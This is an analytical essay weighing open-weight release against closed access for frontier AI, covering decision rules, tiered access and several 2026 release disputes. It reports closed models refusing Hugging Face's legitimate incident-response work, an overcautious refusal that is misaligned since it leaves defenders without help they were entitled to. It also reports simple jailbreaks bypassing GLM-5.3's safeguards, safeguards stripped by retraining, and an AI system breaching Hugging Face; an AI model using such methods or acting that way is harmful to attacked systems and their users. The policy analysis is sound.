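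Misuse risk therefore depends mainly on the least cautious developer. If each of the ten developers has an independent 10% chance of publishing, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If nine have a 5% chance and the tenth has a 50% chance, the figure is 68%. Even if the nine were certain not to publish, it would fall only to 50%.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this can happen even when everyone means well. In the paper's model, several people each estimate the value of an action that any of them could take alone. Each estimate is the true value plus a random error, and anyone whose estimate is positive acts. If *p* is the chance that one person wrongly approves a harmful action, the chance that at least one of *N* people does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. When the true value is below zero by one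 standard deviation of the errors, *p* is about 16%, and with four people the chance that at least one acts is about 50%.

One of Bostrom and colleagues' historical cases closely resembles a decision to release an AI model. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works, and all of them kept it secret. Staff at the *Progressive* magazine believed that this secrecy let a security elite make nuclear policy without public scrutiny. They worked out the mechanism and published it, accepting that it might help other countries build the bomb. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publication was a mistake, but the magazine's decision was enough to end the secrecy that all four governments had kept.

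The 65% figure assumes that developers judge independently, but their judgments are correlated because they read the same studies and hire from the same pool of researchers. If all ten always made the same choice, the chance of a publication would be 10%. Correlation lowers the risk here, although it weakens a financial portfolio, because ten identical mistakes do little more harm than one. Competition raises the risk if one company's release makes its rivals keener to publish.

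Developers' caution varies a good deal in practice. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 to run more safety tests. According to Transformer, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability within weeks of its release, but presented no comparable evaluations. *Beyond the Binary* contrasts Anthropic's closed model Opus 4, which Anthropic flagged as carrying potentially high weapons risks, with DeepSeek's open model R1, which scored higher on general benchmarks in July 2025. Those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so the contrast is better evidence that developers differ in caution than that the two models are equally dangerous.

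Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They can start by sharing data and reasons. If they still disagree, or can't talk to one another, each should demand stronger evidence before acting. In one version of the model, a person deciding alone should act on any positive estimate, but two people should each wait for an estimate of at least 0.54 standard deviations, and four people for at least 1. A developer could likewise count how many others could publish a similar model, and demand stronger evidence the more there are.

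*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes the lesson and observes that people tend to cite the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. The warning is fair here, since established companies could use conformity as an excuse to hold back a rival. The formula also works against caution when any one person can block an action, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can. If ten reviewers must all approve a release, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting, they will block about 65% of the releases that should go ahead.

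### How many companies should have the model?

The number of companies with strong models can affect the risk of power concentration quite differently from the risk of misuse. Suppose several companies have equally strong models, and a group can dominate everyone else only by controlling them all. Each company has an independent 20% chance of falling under the group's control and an independent 10% chance of publishing its weights.

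| Companies with the model | Chance that at least one publishes | Chance that one group controls them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 2 | 19% | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.00001% |

Adding a second company cuts the chance of single control by 16 percentage points and raises the chance of publication by nine points. Adding a third cuts the chance of single control by only about three points and raises the chance of publication by eight. If publication and single control were equally bad, two companies would be the best number. These inputs are invented, but in general a few independent companies provide most of the protection against control by one group, while each additional company further raises the risk of publication.

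But the suppliers have to be independent. If there is a 5% chance that one government takes over every company at once, the chance that a single actor ends up in control can't fall below 5%, no matter how many companies there are. Three companies that are under the same jurisdiction and rent chips from the same cloud provider may count as little more than one.

The companies also have to be able to check one another. If any one of them could seize power and the others couldn't stop it, each new company would add to the risk, just as it adds to the risk of publication.

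### Spreading access, time and safeguards

The developer of a hosted service can control how many people use it, which abilities each user gets and when each group gets them, which isn't possible with published weights. It can start with people who defend computer systems, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, and widen access later. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open ones, so one company can expect to give defenders a head start of roughly six months at most. That helps much less with biology, where Anthropic said in its July statement that it expected defence to take years even in the best case.

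*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a step between using a hosted model and downloading it. Customers retrain the model on their own data while the weights stay on the provider's servers. They get a model suited to their work, and the provider can still watch for misuse and cut them off. (Thinking Machines sells such a service.) This spreads the ability to shape a model more widely than an ordinary public service does, but the provider can still take that ability away.

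Safeguards can be spread too. Gutfraind interviewed experts in counter-terrorism and electrical engineering and found that both groups rely on several layers of defence, which can work even against events nobody predicted. Against biological attacks, the layers include the model's own safeguards and the screening of DNA orders.

Suppose a hosted model's safeguards stop 80% of would-be attackers, and screening outside the model stops 80% of the rest, so 4% get through. Publishing the weights removes the model's safeguards and raises the share who get through to 20%. Without screening, publication would have raised it from 20% to 100%. In this example, screening cuts the number of extra attackers that publication lets through from 80 in every hundred to 16. Protections outside the model therefore reduce misuse and also reduce how much publishing the weights adds to it.

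The layers must not fail together, but they might, because a model that helped someone design a virus could also help them get past the checks on orders. Screening also depends on the least cautious supplier, since an attacker needs only one that doesn't check, and Righetti found that suppliers applied the guidelines unevenly.

Tse and colleagues include these outside protections in their risk thresholds. In their view, whether a model is too dangerous to publish depends partly on how well society can withstand and recover from the harm, so the same model could be safe to publish in one place and unsafe in another. That is sensible, but a developer can't confine published weights to the places that are ready for them. An epidemic that starts in the least prepared country can reach the best prepared one, so the threshold would have to suit the least prepared country.

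### Tiers of release and the evidence for each

Several recent proposals apply these ideas through tiers of access. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, sort models by purpose. Models for learning would have deliberately limited abilities and open weights. Researchers and businesses would get stronger models, with more registration and monitoring as the models become more capable. Only vetted organisations could use frontier models, and nobody could download their weights.

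Preferably, an independent body would assign each model to a tier based on four factors: its ability, how far it can act without human approval, how serious mistakes would be in its field, and its declared use and safety record. The strictest tier indicated by any one factor would apply. A model of modest ability that could acquire resources or change its own deployment would therefore count as a frontier model.

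Tse and colleagues sort models into three risk zones. A developer may publish a model in the green zone, where the risk is broadly acceptable even after somebody has retrained the model to do harm. In the yellow zone, the developer should release the model in stages or to approved users. In the red zone, the developer should suspend the release. Tse and colleagues want developers to test the worst case by trying to remove the model's safeguards, and to test again after any important change to its data, training or tools.

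Z.ai, which helped write that framework, released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then wider groups could use it as a service, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The stages gave defenders some time, but the weights still became public.

*Beyond the Binary* suggests that developers justify a release with a safety case, a structured argument that links precise safety claims to evidence. For models too risky to publish, it proposes letting only credentialed researchers download the weights, as medical databases such as the UK Biobank do with patient data. Other users could experiment in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can't see the weights. A sandbox gives researchers less freedom than a download, but downloads are less secure because one careless laboratory could leak the weights.

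| Access | What the developer should be able to show first | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model for vetted organisations | Checked identities, records of use and a way to revoke access | Toh and Jain |
| Weights for approved researchers | Credentials, and security good enough to prevent leaks | *Beyond the Binary* |
| Weights for everyone | Acceptable risk even after malicious retraining | Tse and colleagues |

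The hardest question is how much evidence justifies moving a model up a tier. Thinking Machines recommends choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each step, but says it has not settled what that evidence should be or what should stop the process. It published its Inkling models after internal tests, tests by four outside organisations and an attempt to retrain the models to comply with harmful requests. It concluded that the models were unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open models. That comparison is reasonable for one release, but the baseline moves as more open models are released, which can hide a gradual rise in risk.

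These tests also reveal little about power. Toh and Jain define the right breadth of access as the widest that keeps expected harm below a limit set by a regulator, and none of their four criteria covers who gains control over others. They concede that restricting frontier models "concentrates capability in fewer hands", and hope that broad access to the middle tier and access for vetted researchers will limit the damage. But the uses they list for frontier models are in defence, aviation, finance and critical infrastructure, where many of the organisations are already powerful. A tier system designed to address both dangers would also record how many separate organisations have access, whether they answer to the same people, and who can cut them off, none of which requires a forecast.

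### Capping each risk

Tiers usually depend on a risk cap, a limit on one kind of risk that an option must meet to be considered. A regulator could cap misuse and power concentration separately and seem to avoid comparing them. In the three-option example, the regulator might allow a loss of at most 50 points if attackers are favoured and at most 50 if exclusive access yields dominance. Open weights lose 100 points in the first case, and partners-only access loses 120 in the second. Only the safeguarded public service, which loses 40 in each case, meets both caps.

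The choice of caps determines the result, even though the regulator didn't have to use any probabilities and could have asked biosecurity experts to set one cap and constitutional lawyers to set the other.

| Cap on losses from attacks | Cap on losses from dominance | Options that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | Public service |
| 30 | 120 | Partners only |
| 100 | 30 | Open weights |
| 30 | 30 | None |

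A regulator that deliberately chooses caps of 30 and 120 over caps of 50 and 50 accepts 80 more points of loss from dominance to avoid 30 points of loss from attacks. If it thinks the two worlds are equally likely, it is treating a point lost to attacks as at least 2.7 times as bad as a point lost to dominance.

Caps on expected harm also imply an exchange rate between misuse and power concentration. Suppose a regulator is considering lowering its cap on misuse from 5,000 expected deaths a year to 4,000. To comply, a company would have to cut off so many users that the yearly chance of a permanent dictatorship rose by 0.002 percentage points. If the regulator lowers the cap knowing this, it has treated the dictatorship as no worse than 50 million deaths. Economists call this implied rate a shadow price.

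The regulator may not agree with the implied rate, but calculating it shows whether the two caps make sense together. If different agencies set them without consulting each other, the caps may imply that a dictatorship is as bad as 50 million deaths in one decision and two billion in the next.

Caps also have to limit something people can measure. Nobody can measure a small change in the chance of dictatorship, so if one cap limited that chance and another limited misuse, the misuse cap would decide every case. A cap on something observable would work better, such as a rule that no company may use a frontier model internally for more than three months before outside auditors can examine it.

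### Options that are better on both counts

No option in the example meets caps of 30 and 30, but a developer can add options. Suppose it runs the public service as before but gives defenders early access and guarantees access to independent researchers. Defenders repair some flaws before attackers exploit them, and researchers might notice if the company is using the model to gain power. The improved service loses 30 points where attackers are favoured, 30 where exclusive access yields dominance, and 5 otherwise.

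The plain service loses 40, 40 and 5, so the improved one is never worse and is better in two of the three worlds. Decision theorists say that the improved service dominates the plain one. If the developer multiplies losses from a company's dominance by an exchange rate *w*, the improvement saves 10 × (chance that attackers are favoured) + 10*w* × (chance that exclusive access yields dominance). This saving is never negative, whatever the probabilities, as long as *w* is positive.

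The improvement also settles some harder comparisons, such as those under the three sets of probabilities used for the expected-value rule.

| Probabilities | Best of the original options | Improved service |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 80% | Open weights, 11 | 10 |
| 20%, 10%, 70% | Public service, 15.5 | 12.5 |
| 40%, 5%, 55% | Partners only, 18.25 | 16.25 |

The improved service now has the lowest expected loss in all three cases, so people who disagreed about the probabilities can agree on what to do. Someone who gives dominance enough weight will still want to publish, but at the middle set of probabilities, the weight needed rises from about 2.8 to 5.25.

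Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (June 2026), think people overlook such options because the debate has split into two camps, one afraid of open models and the other afraid of a few powerful companies. Private companies already let outsiders evaluate their models, but the companies decide who gets access, when, and how much the public learns. Asawa and Gonzalez want new public-interest institutions with permanent funding from governments, industry and philanthropists. Researchers at these institutions could examine the inner workings of frontier models under rules that the companies don't control.

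A trusted institution with access to closed models would probably help reduce both misuse and power concentration. Thinking Machines points out that researchers learned how shallow models' refusals are only because they could study open weights directly. The institution could do similar work on a closed model without giving attackers the weights, and could advise officials who now depend on AI companies for expertise. It would do much less for a hospital or small country that wanted a copy nobody else could switch off. Its independence would need protection because governments and AI companies would fund it.

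A technical option is to separate a model's dangerous abilities from the rest. Tse and colleagues describe early work that puts selected abilities into modules during training, so that a developer can publish the general model and withhold those modules. If it worked, the public could have a model that was good at law and engineering but knew little virology. Researchers have shown this only at small scale. A strong model might also work out the missing knowledge by general reasoning, or use dangerous documents that a user gives it.

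DNA screening is the clearest example of a safeguard that reduces misuse risk while giving hardly anyone power over others. It makes biological attacks harder, and it is one of the "uniform improvements" that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend. Developers and governments clearly have more of these improvements left to make.

Most improvements have drawbacks that the example leaves out, though. Vetting defenders takes money and staff and may delay ordinary customers. If the delay raised the loss in the world with neither danger from 5 points to 12, the improved service would no longer be better in every respect. At probabilities of 20%, 10% and 70%, its expected loss would be 17.4, which is worse than the plain service's 15.5. Easy improvements also run out, so a company that already screens users, warns defenders early and admits independent researchers will eventually have to choose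 between a little more misuse risk and a little more concentrated power.

### Spreading across moral views

That choice depends partly on moral questions, such as whether future generations matter as much as people alive today and whether a comfortable life can make up for being dominated. A developer that finds several answers plausible could avoid relying entirely on one, much as an investor avoids putting all their money into one company.

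Holden Karnofsky described a version of this, called worldview diversification, in 2016 for Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. A funder following this approach puts substantial resources behind each worldview it finds highly plausible. It might give one share of its budget to helping people alive today, another to animals and another to the long-term future. Money suits this approach because it is divisible, and because the first million dollars spent on a neglected problem usually does more good than the hundredth.

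The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a different method, the moral parliament, which he developed with Toby Ord. Each moral view gets imaginary delegates in proportion to how likely the decision-maker thinks it is to be right, and the delegates bargain and vote. Delegates who care intensely about a few issues can give way on others in return for support, so those representing a view held with 10% confidence may still get what matters most to them.

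The best option can depend heavily on how much weight the developer gives to dominance. Suppose it is torn between two views, one that weighs dominance as the original table does and one that weighs it ten times as heavily. With probabilities of 20%, 10% and 70%, and only the original three options, the first view favours the public service and the second favours publishing the model weights. How confident must the developer be in the second view before it publishes?

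| Method | Confidence needed to publish |
|---|---|
| Average the two views' losses | More than about 20% |
| Let delegates vote, without bargaining | More than 50% |
| Rescale each view's losses to the same range, then average | More than about 74% |

Averaging gives great influence to the view on which the stakes are larger. A view that rated dictatorship a thousand times worse than the table does could control the decision with very little support. Rescaling prevents this by making the gap between the best and worst options the same size on both views, but the result then depends on which other options are included. If the developer removes partners-only access, which both views rank last, the confidence needed to publish falls from 74% to 50%. Each method implies a different exchange rate between attacks and dominance, and the developer still has to choose one.

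These methods are also harder to apply to a single release, because it can't be divided. A funder with 30% confidence in a view can give it 30% of the money, but a developer can't publish 30% of the weights. The developer could hold a lottery with a 30% chance of publication, which would be fair to the views in a sense, but few people would accept a lottery over a possible epidemic. Bostrom suggested that delegates should bargain as though a lottery weighted by votes would decide the matter, but that the option with the most votes should then win. This encourages compromise, but it helps only if there is something to offer the losing side.

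A long series of release decisions gives delegates more to trade than a single decision does. Delegates worried about attacks could insist on withholding a model that excels at virology. In return, they could agree to publish one that is good at political strategy and poor at biology, and to guarantee researchers access to both. Each side would get its way on the decisions it cares about most. Forethought's recommendations on AI-enabled coups similarly treat each ability differently. The bargain would be fragile, though, because the developer can't withdraw a published model if the other side breaks its promise, and a promise to publish later is of little use if somebody has made their power permanent in the meantime.

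Leaving different developers to follow different moral views doesn't solve the problem either. If ten companies sincerely hold different views about freedom and death, and one company's view leads it to publish a model that helps people build viruses, everyone is exposed to the risk.

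## What the rules say about two disputes of 2026

In 2026, companies and governments faced choices much like those in the three-option example, but without a table of losses. One dispute was about whether Anthropic should hold back its strongest models and decide who could use them. The other was about whether developers should publish the weights of models that are good at hacking. Most of the arguments in these disputes imply a decision rule, though hardly anyone involved named one.

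### Anthropic's restricted models

On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not put its new model Claude Mythos Preview on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

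The restriction was meant to give defenders time to repair as much as they could before other developers reached the same level, which Anthropic expected to happen soon. By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced places for about 150 more organisations. Some outsiders agreed with the policy, including the software developer Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

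On 9 June, Anthropic began selling Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5 to its vetted partners. When Fable 5's safeguards block a request in a risky area such as biology or hacking, an older, weaker model usually answers instead. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reports that at least 95% of sessions never needed the weaker model. Anthropic said it had become more confident in its safeguards. It had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing just over a week earlier, which gave it a commercial reason to want a top model that anyone could buy.

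One of the safeguards deliberately weakened Fable 5's answers, without telling users, when they asked for help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the systems that train large models. Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page document, and researchers found it within hours. Goldman (2026) describes the reaction in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, which would increase the imbalance of power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy supported the claim that AI safety is hype to justify monopoly. Anthropic apologised the next day and said it would make the limits visible.

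Anthropic had estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. That figure is a poor measure of the effect on power, because the few people who ask for help with training large models are the ones who might build a competitor. When Anthropic made the limits visible, it ended the deception and let those people take their work elsewhere, but it kept the advantage of using its own model without the limits.

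### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department's export-control order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Anthropic noted that the ban on foreign users covered its own foreign employees. Officials were therefore deciding which of a private company's employees could use its product.

The government lifted the controls after Anthropic accepted several conditions. According to the technology site 9to5Mac, the company agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for future releases. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that the company restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations after the government approved.

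The episode shows that keeping a model closed gives power to the state as well as to the developer. A Brazilian hospital that relied on Fable 5 would have lost access because of an unexplained security concern in Washington, while a hospital running its own copy of an open model would have been unaffected. The immediate harm was fairly small, since the interruption lasted 19 days and Anthropic's other models kept running. The agreement about future releases could matter much more, because officials could use it to stop a dangerous model before anyone is hurt or to favour companies that do what they ask.

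The people involved counted quite different harms.

| Party | Harm counted | Causal claim | Numbers given and left out | Rule implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in April | Attacks on critical software | Defenders with a head start will repair flaws before attackers find them | Over 10,000 flaws found, but no estimate of damage prevented | Pay to keep options open |
| Critics of the hidden limits | One company pulling ahead in AI research | Exclusive use of the best model widens its lead | No estimate of the lead | Cap any one company's advantage |
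| US government | A threat to national security | People can bypass the model's safeguards | None in its letter to Anthropic | Cap misuse, whatever the lost benefits |

The entry for the government's causal claim is Anthropic's understanding of it, because the letter didn't give details.

### Was the April restriction right?

A rough expected-value calculation supports the restriction. Anthropic guesses that cybercrime costs the world around $500 billion a year. If selling Mythos Preview to everyone would have raised that by 10% for the 63 days until Fable 5 was ready, the restriction saved about $8.6 billion. To compare this with the risk of power concentration, we can again treat a permanent dictatorship as equivalent to 100 million deaths and use Greenblatt's value of $1 million to $10 million per death. The restriction then did more harm than good if it raised the chance of such a dictatorship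 by more than about one in 12,000 at $1 million per death, or one in 120,000 at $10 million. The 10% is a guess, and the calculation leaves out what the public could have done with a better model in those two months.

If 63 days of restricted access raised the risk that much, it was more likely through Anthropic's own research than through the launch partners. The partners included Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic and with each other, so it is hard to see how any one of them could have used the model to dominate the rest. If the model doubled the pace of Anthropic's research while rivals continued at the old pace, Anthropic gained about two extra months of progress, which rivals could make up. If it made the research ten times as fast, Anthropic gained more than 18 extra months.

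The answer therefore depends most on how much a developer's research speeds up while nobody else has its model, which is not known. METR later found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This suggests the smaller advantage, though the finding covers a later period and other companies were speeding up too. The April restriction was probably right, but the same policy could be wrong for a later model that does most of the research itself.

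Maximin gives a less stable answer. In April, Anthropic didn't think its safeguards were good enough for a public service, the option maximin favours in the three-option example. It had to choose between selling a model with inadequate safeguards and restricting it. Under maximin, a developer would have to sell the model to everyone at once if it considered permanent dominance after two months a realistic possibility and worse than a wave of cyberattacks. It would restrict the model if it didn't count that possibility as realistic. By June the safeguarded service existed, and maximin favours it in either case, provided the safeguards work reasonably well.

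On a portfolio view, Project Glasswing left control concentrated, even though about 50 organisations used the model at first and about 200 later. Every partner depended on one company, which was subject to one government, and the launch partners were all based in the United States. The order of 12 June showed how little independence that left them. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body joining private and public organisations might eventually run such work. If several governments oversaw that body, it would spread control better than adding more American partners would, although it would also give more people a chance to leak the model.

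The government's order is the hardest decision to defend under any of the rules, because so little is known about the threat. If Anthropic was right that other public models could already do what the jailbreak allowed, attackers could switch to one of those, and the order prevented almost nothing. If the jailbreak unlocked most of what Mythos could do, 19 days without Fable 5 was a small loss. The public couldn't check which was true, though officials may have known.

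### Kimi K3 and the open letter

The dispute over open weights began in earnest on 16 July, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. The Trump administration was already considering measures against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers that it accused of distilling American models. But David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, took the other side, charging that the leading closed developers "want the government to eliminate their open source competition" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

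On 24 July, Microsoft published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. The signatories argue that open weights strengthen competition, so that the gains from AI don't go to only a few companies, and keep customers from depending on a single provider.

The letter's signatories also make a case about safety, pointing out that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". They expect a wide community of researchers to find weaknesses and build better safeguards, and they think defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They concede that nobody controls weights after publication and that modified copies are hard to trace. In response, they propose tying protections to "real and demonstrated harms".

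Eight of Anthropic's eleven launch partners for Mythos Preview, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed the letter. Some of its warnings about a few companies controlling AI therefore came from companies with early access to a restricted model. A company can consistently want both that access and a free supply of open models.

### Amodei's reply

Anthropic didn't sign the letter, and on 27 July Dario Amodei explained why. He wrote that he had never wanted a ban on open weights and that he regards open models without dangerous abilities as a public good. He agreed with much of the letter, including its points about competition and customers' control.

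Amodei's main fear is that authoritarian states will use the strongest AI to dominate others or repress their own people. Both he and the signatories therefore fear concentrated power, he mostly in states and they mostly in companies, so the dispute is not one of safety against freedom. He is less worried about misuse by criminals and terrorists. He thinks open weights are irrelevant to his main fear, because a state can use its own models whether or not it publishes them.

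Anthropic's statement proposes three policies:

- Stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
- Deter large-scale distillation of American models.
- Require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

The chip controls would reduce one kind of power concentration and increase another. If they work, the Chinese government will have less powerful AI, and American companies and the American government will have a larger share of the world's powerful AI. In April, Anthropic wrote that the US and its allies must keep a "decisive lead". Two months later, the US government switched off Anthropic's best models. People who trust American institutions to restrain whoever leads in AI will accept this tradeoff, but people who live elsewhere, or who see the June order as a warning, may not.

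The two sides' disagreement about misuse is factual. The signatories think broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology, and wants tests before each release to settle the question.

### What the tests found

UK AISI and CAISI published the first official tests of Kimi K3 a week after its launch. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a trial on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code inside the Chrome browser. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker hijack the target. Kimi K3 never achieved it, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws. The institutes also tested the models on a simulated company network where a full attack takes 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with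 step 11 for GLM-5.2, which had been the best open model at hacking in June, and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the full attack in one of ten attempts.

A real attacker using Kimi K3 would be closer to one using a closed model than these scores suggest. The institutes switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but customers get those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. The simulated network was also easier to attack than most real ones, since nobody was defending it and its builders had deliberately left a way in.

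Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came much closer to the frontier. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company specifically trained it to find flaws. In Z.ai's own tests, only Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were better at turning flaws into working attacks. Z.ai announced the model in August and planned to publish the weights about two weeks later, citing safety. Baptista and Chen quote an observer who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly giving that reason for a delay. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, still warned that open models this good at hacking would probably speed up attacks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

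Anthropic published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, its researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that they got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple tricks that failed against Claude. They acknowledge that the model could also help defenders. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthropic had considered this ability too dangerous to sell in April, and about five months later a model with it was free to download.

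GLM-5.3's skill at cyberattacks matters more than how easily its safeguards can be bypassed, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards by retraining. An outside test suggests that the comparison with Mythos Preview may overstate that skill. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for any open model, but that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models and repeatedly ignored instructions in other tests.

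Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, replied to Anthropic on 6 October. According to Blanco, his main point was that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its weights came out. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions. If the model had been causing an average of one serious attack a month, and investigators could trace every attack to it, the chance of seeing none in the first month would have been about 37%. If they could trace only one in ten, the chance would have been about 90%. Attribution is difficult because an attacker who runs a private copy leaves no records with the developer. A month without an attributed attack is also almost no evidence about the risk of a disaster that might happen once in ten years.

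### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best evidence that open models help defenders comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In July an AI system broke in through a malicious dataset, stole passwords and other credentials, and spread through the company's internal systems over a weekend. The company had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It first tried leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the requests were full of real attack code. It then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days, without sending any of the stolen credentials outside the company.

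Fortune (2026) later reported that Anthropic's Opus and Fable were the models that refused much of the work. The attacker turned out to be a combination of OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. So closed models carried out the attack, other closed models refused much of the response work, and a Chinese open model did that work instead.

This supports the signatories' claims that closed models can fail dangerously and that defenders need a model no provider can block. It is much weaker evidence for publishing stronger models, because GLM-5.2 was already public and good enough. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Better vetting might have solved part of the problem. Since October, Anthropic has offered security professionals three tiers of access with fewer blocks. But a company under attack would still have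 to get approval in advance and send its stolen data to an outside provider.

### Activists under authoritarian rule

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, made the argument more concretely in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in the Journal of Democracy in November.

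Gladstein asks readers to imagine a dissident planning the next day's protest with an AI assistant. If she uses a closed model, her questions go to a company's servers, where a government can demand them or a spy or dishonest employee can steal them. She may also be unable to pay for the service, because billions of people lack a bank card that these companies accept. Running a model on her own computer avoids these problems. Gladstein has helped activists use AI to build online museums for political prisoners and tools for communicating when a government shuts down the internet.

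He counts a harm that almost everyone else in the dispute leaves out, and the way it happens is easy to follow, which is rare for claims about power. But he concedes that models small enough to run on a phone are too weak to power the assistants activists need. Activists would have to get better hardware, and their government would still have far more of it.

Activists also don't need a model that is good at hacking. Amodei's position would allow developers to publish every model except those most capable of hacking or biology, and a dissident could still use one of the published models to plan a protest in private. But Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's skill at hacking to its general strength in programming and reasoning, which also makes an assistant useful. A limit on hacking ability would therefore also limit how good a private assistant could be, and it would become more restrictive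 as ordinary assistants improved.

| Party | Harm counted | Causal claim | Numbers given and left out | Rule implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The letter's signatories | A few companies controlling AI, and closed models failing unseen | Open weights spread power and help defenders more | None | Spread control widely, and restrict only after harm has occurred |
| Amodei and Anthropic | Authoritarian dominance, then misuse | Chips decide which state leads, and attackers may gain more than defenders | Test scores and lags, but no probability of a disaster | Cap misuse at a level that tests can check |
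| Gladstein | Surveillance of activists and journalists | Only a private copy keeps their plans from the authorities | Dozens of activists helped, but no estimate of how many need strong models | Give political freedom priority |

### Should Z.ai have published GLM-5.3?

By Anthropic's figure, cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, so a 1% increase over five months would cost about $2 billion. If GLM-5.3 helped attackers enough to raise losses by 3% and defenders enough to cut them by 1%, publishing it cost the world about $4 billion. With those percentages swapped, it saved about $4 billion. Nobody has measured either effect. Test scores measure a model's skills, which both attackers and defenders can use.

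Of the facts we lack, whether open weights help attackers or defenders more would change the answer most. Amodei and the signatories already agree that open weights strengthen competition, at least for some uses. If publishing weights also reduced the damage from attacks, it would be better on both counts, and nobody would need an exchange rate between them. If it increased the damage, we would still have to weigh that damage against freedom. At the lower value used earlier for a dictatorship, a loss of $4 billion would be worth accepting to cut the chance of a permanent dictatorship by one in 24,000.

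Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian state will dominate the world with its own secret model. This is probably the worst outcome anyone would consider, and by his account it is about equally bad whatever other developers publish. Under maximin, the decision would therefore depend on a trivial difference between the options in that one outcome. Minimax regret avoids this problem by comparing only the harms that publication can change. For a model like GLM-5.3, publishing could lead to a wave of attacks, while withholding could increase dependence on a few companies and their governments. Unless someone thinks that a few months of such dependence could become permanent, the attacks are the larger regret, and the rule favours offering a safeguarded service first and publishing the model later.

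A risk cap fits Amodei's proposal best, but he doesn't say where the limit should be, and that choice would largely determine which models could be published. A rule against publishing any model that takes over the institutes' simulated network even once would have blocked Kimi K3, which did so in one of ten attempts. A rule against publishing models that achieve arbitrary code execution on the Chrome flaws would have allowed Kimi K3 and probably blocked GLM-5.3.

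The signatories' standard of demonstrated harm has the opposite weakness. It protects developers from officials who restrict models on a vague suspicion, a reasonable worry after June. For biology, though, it would mean waiting for the first AI-assisted epidemic before restricting a model. By then, nobody could withdraw the weights that had made the epidemic possible.

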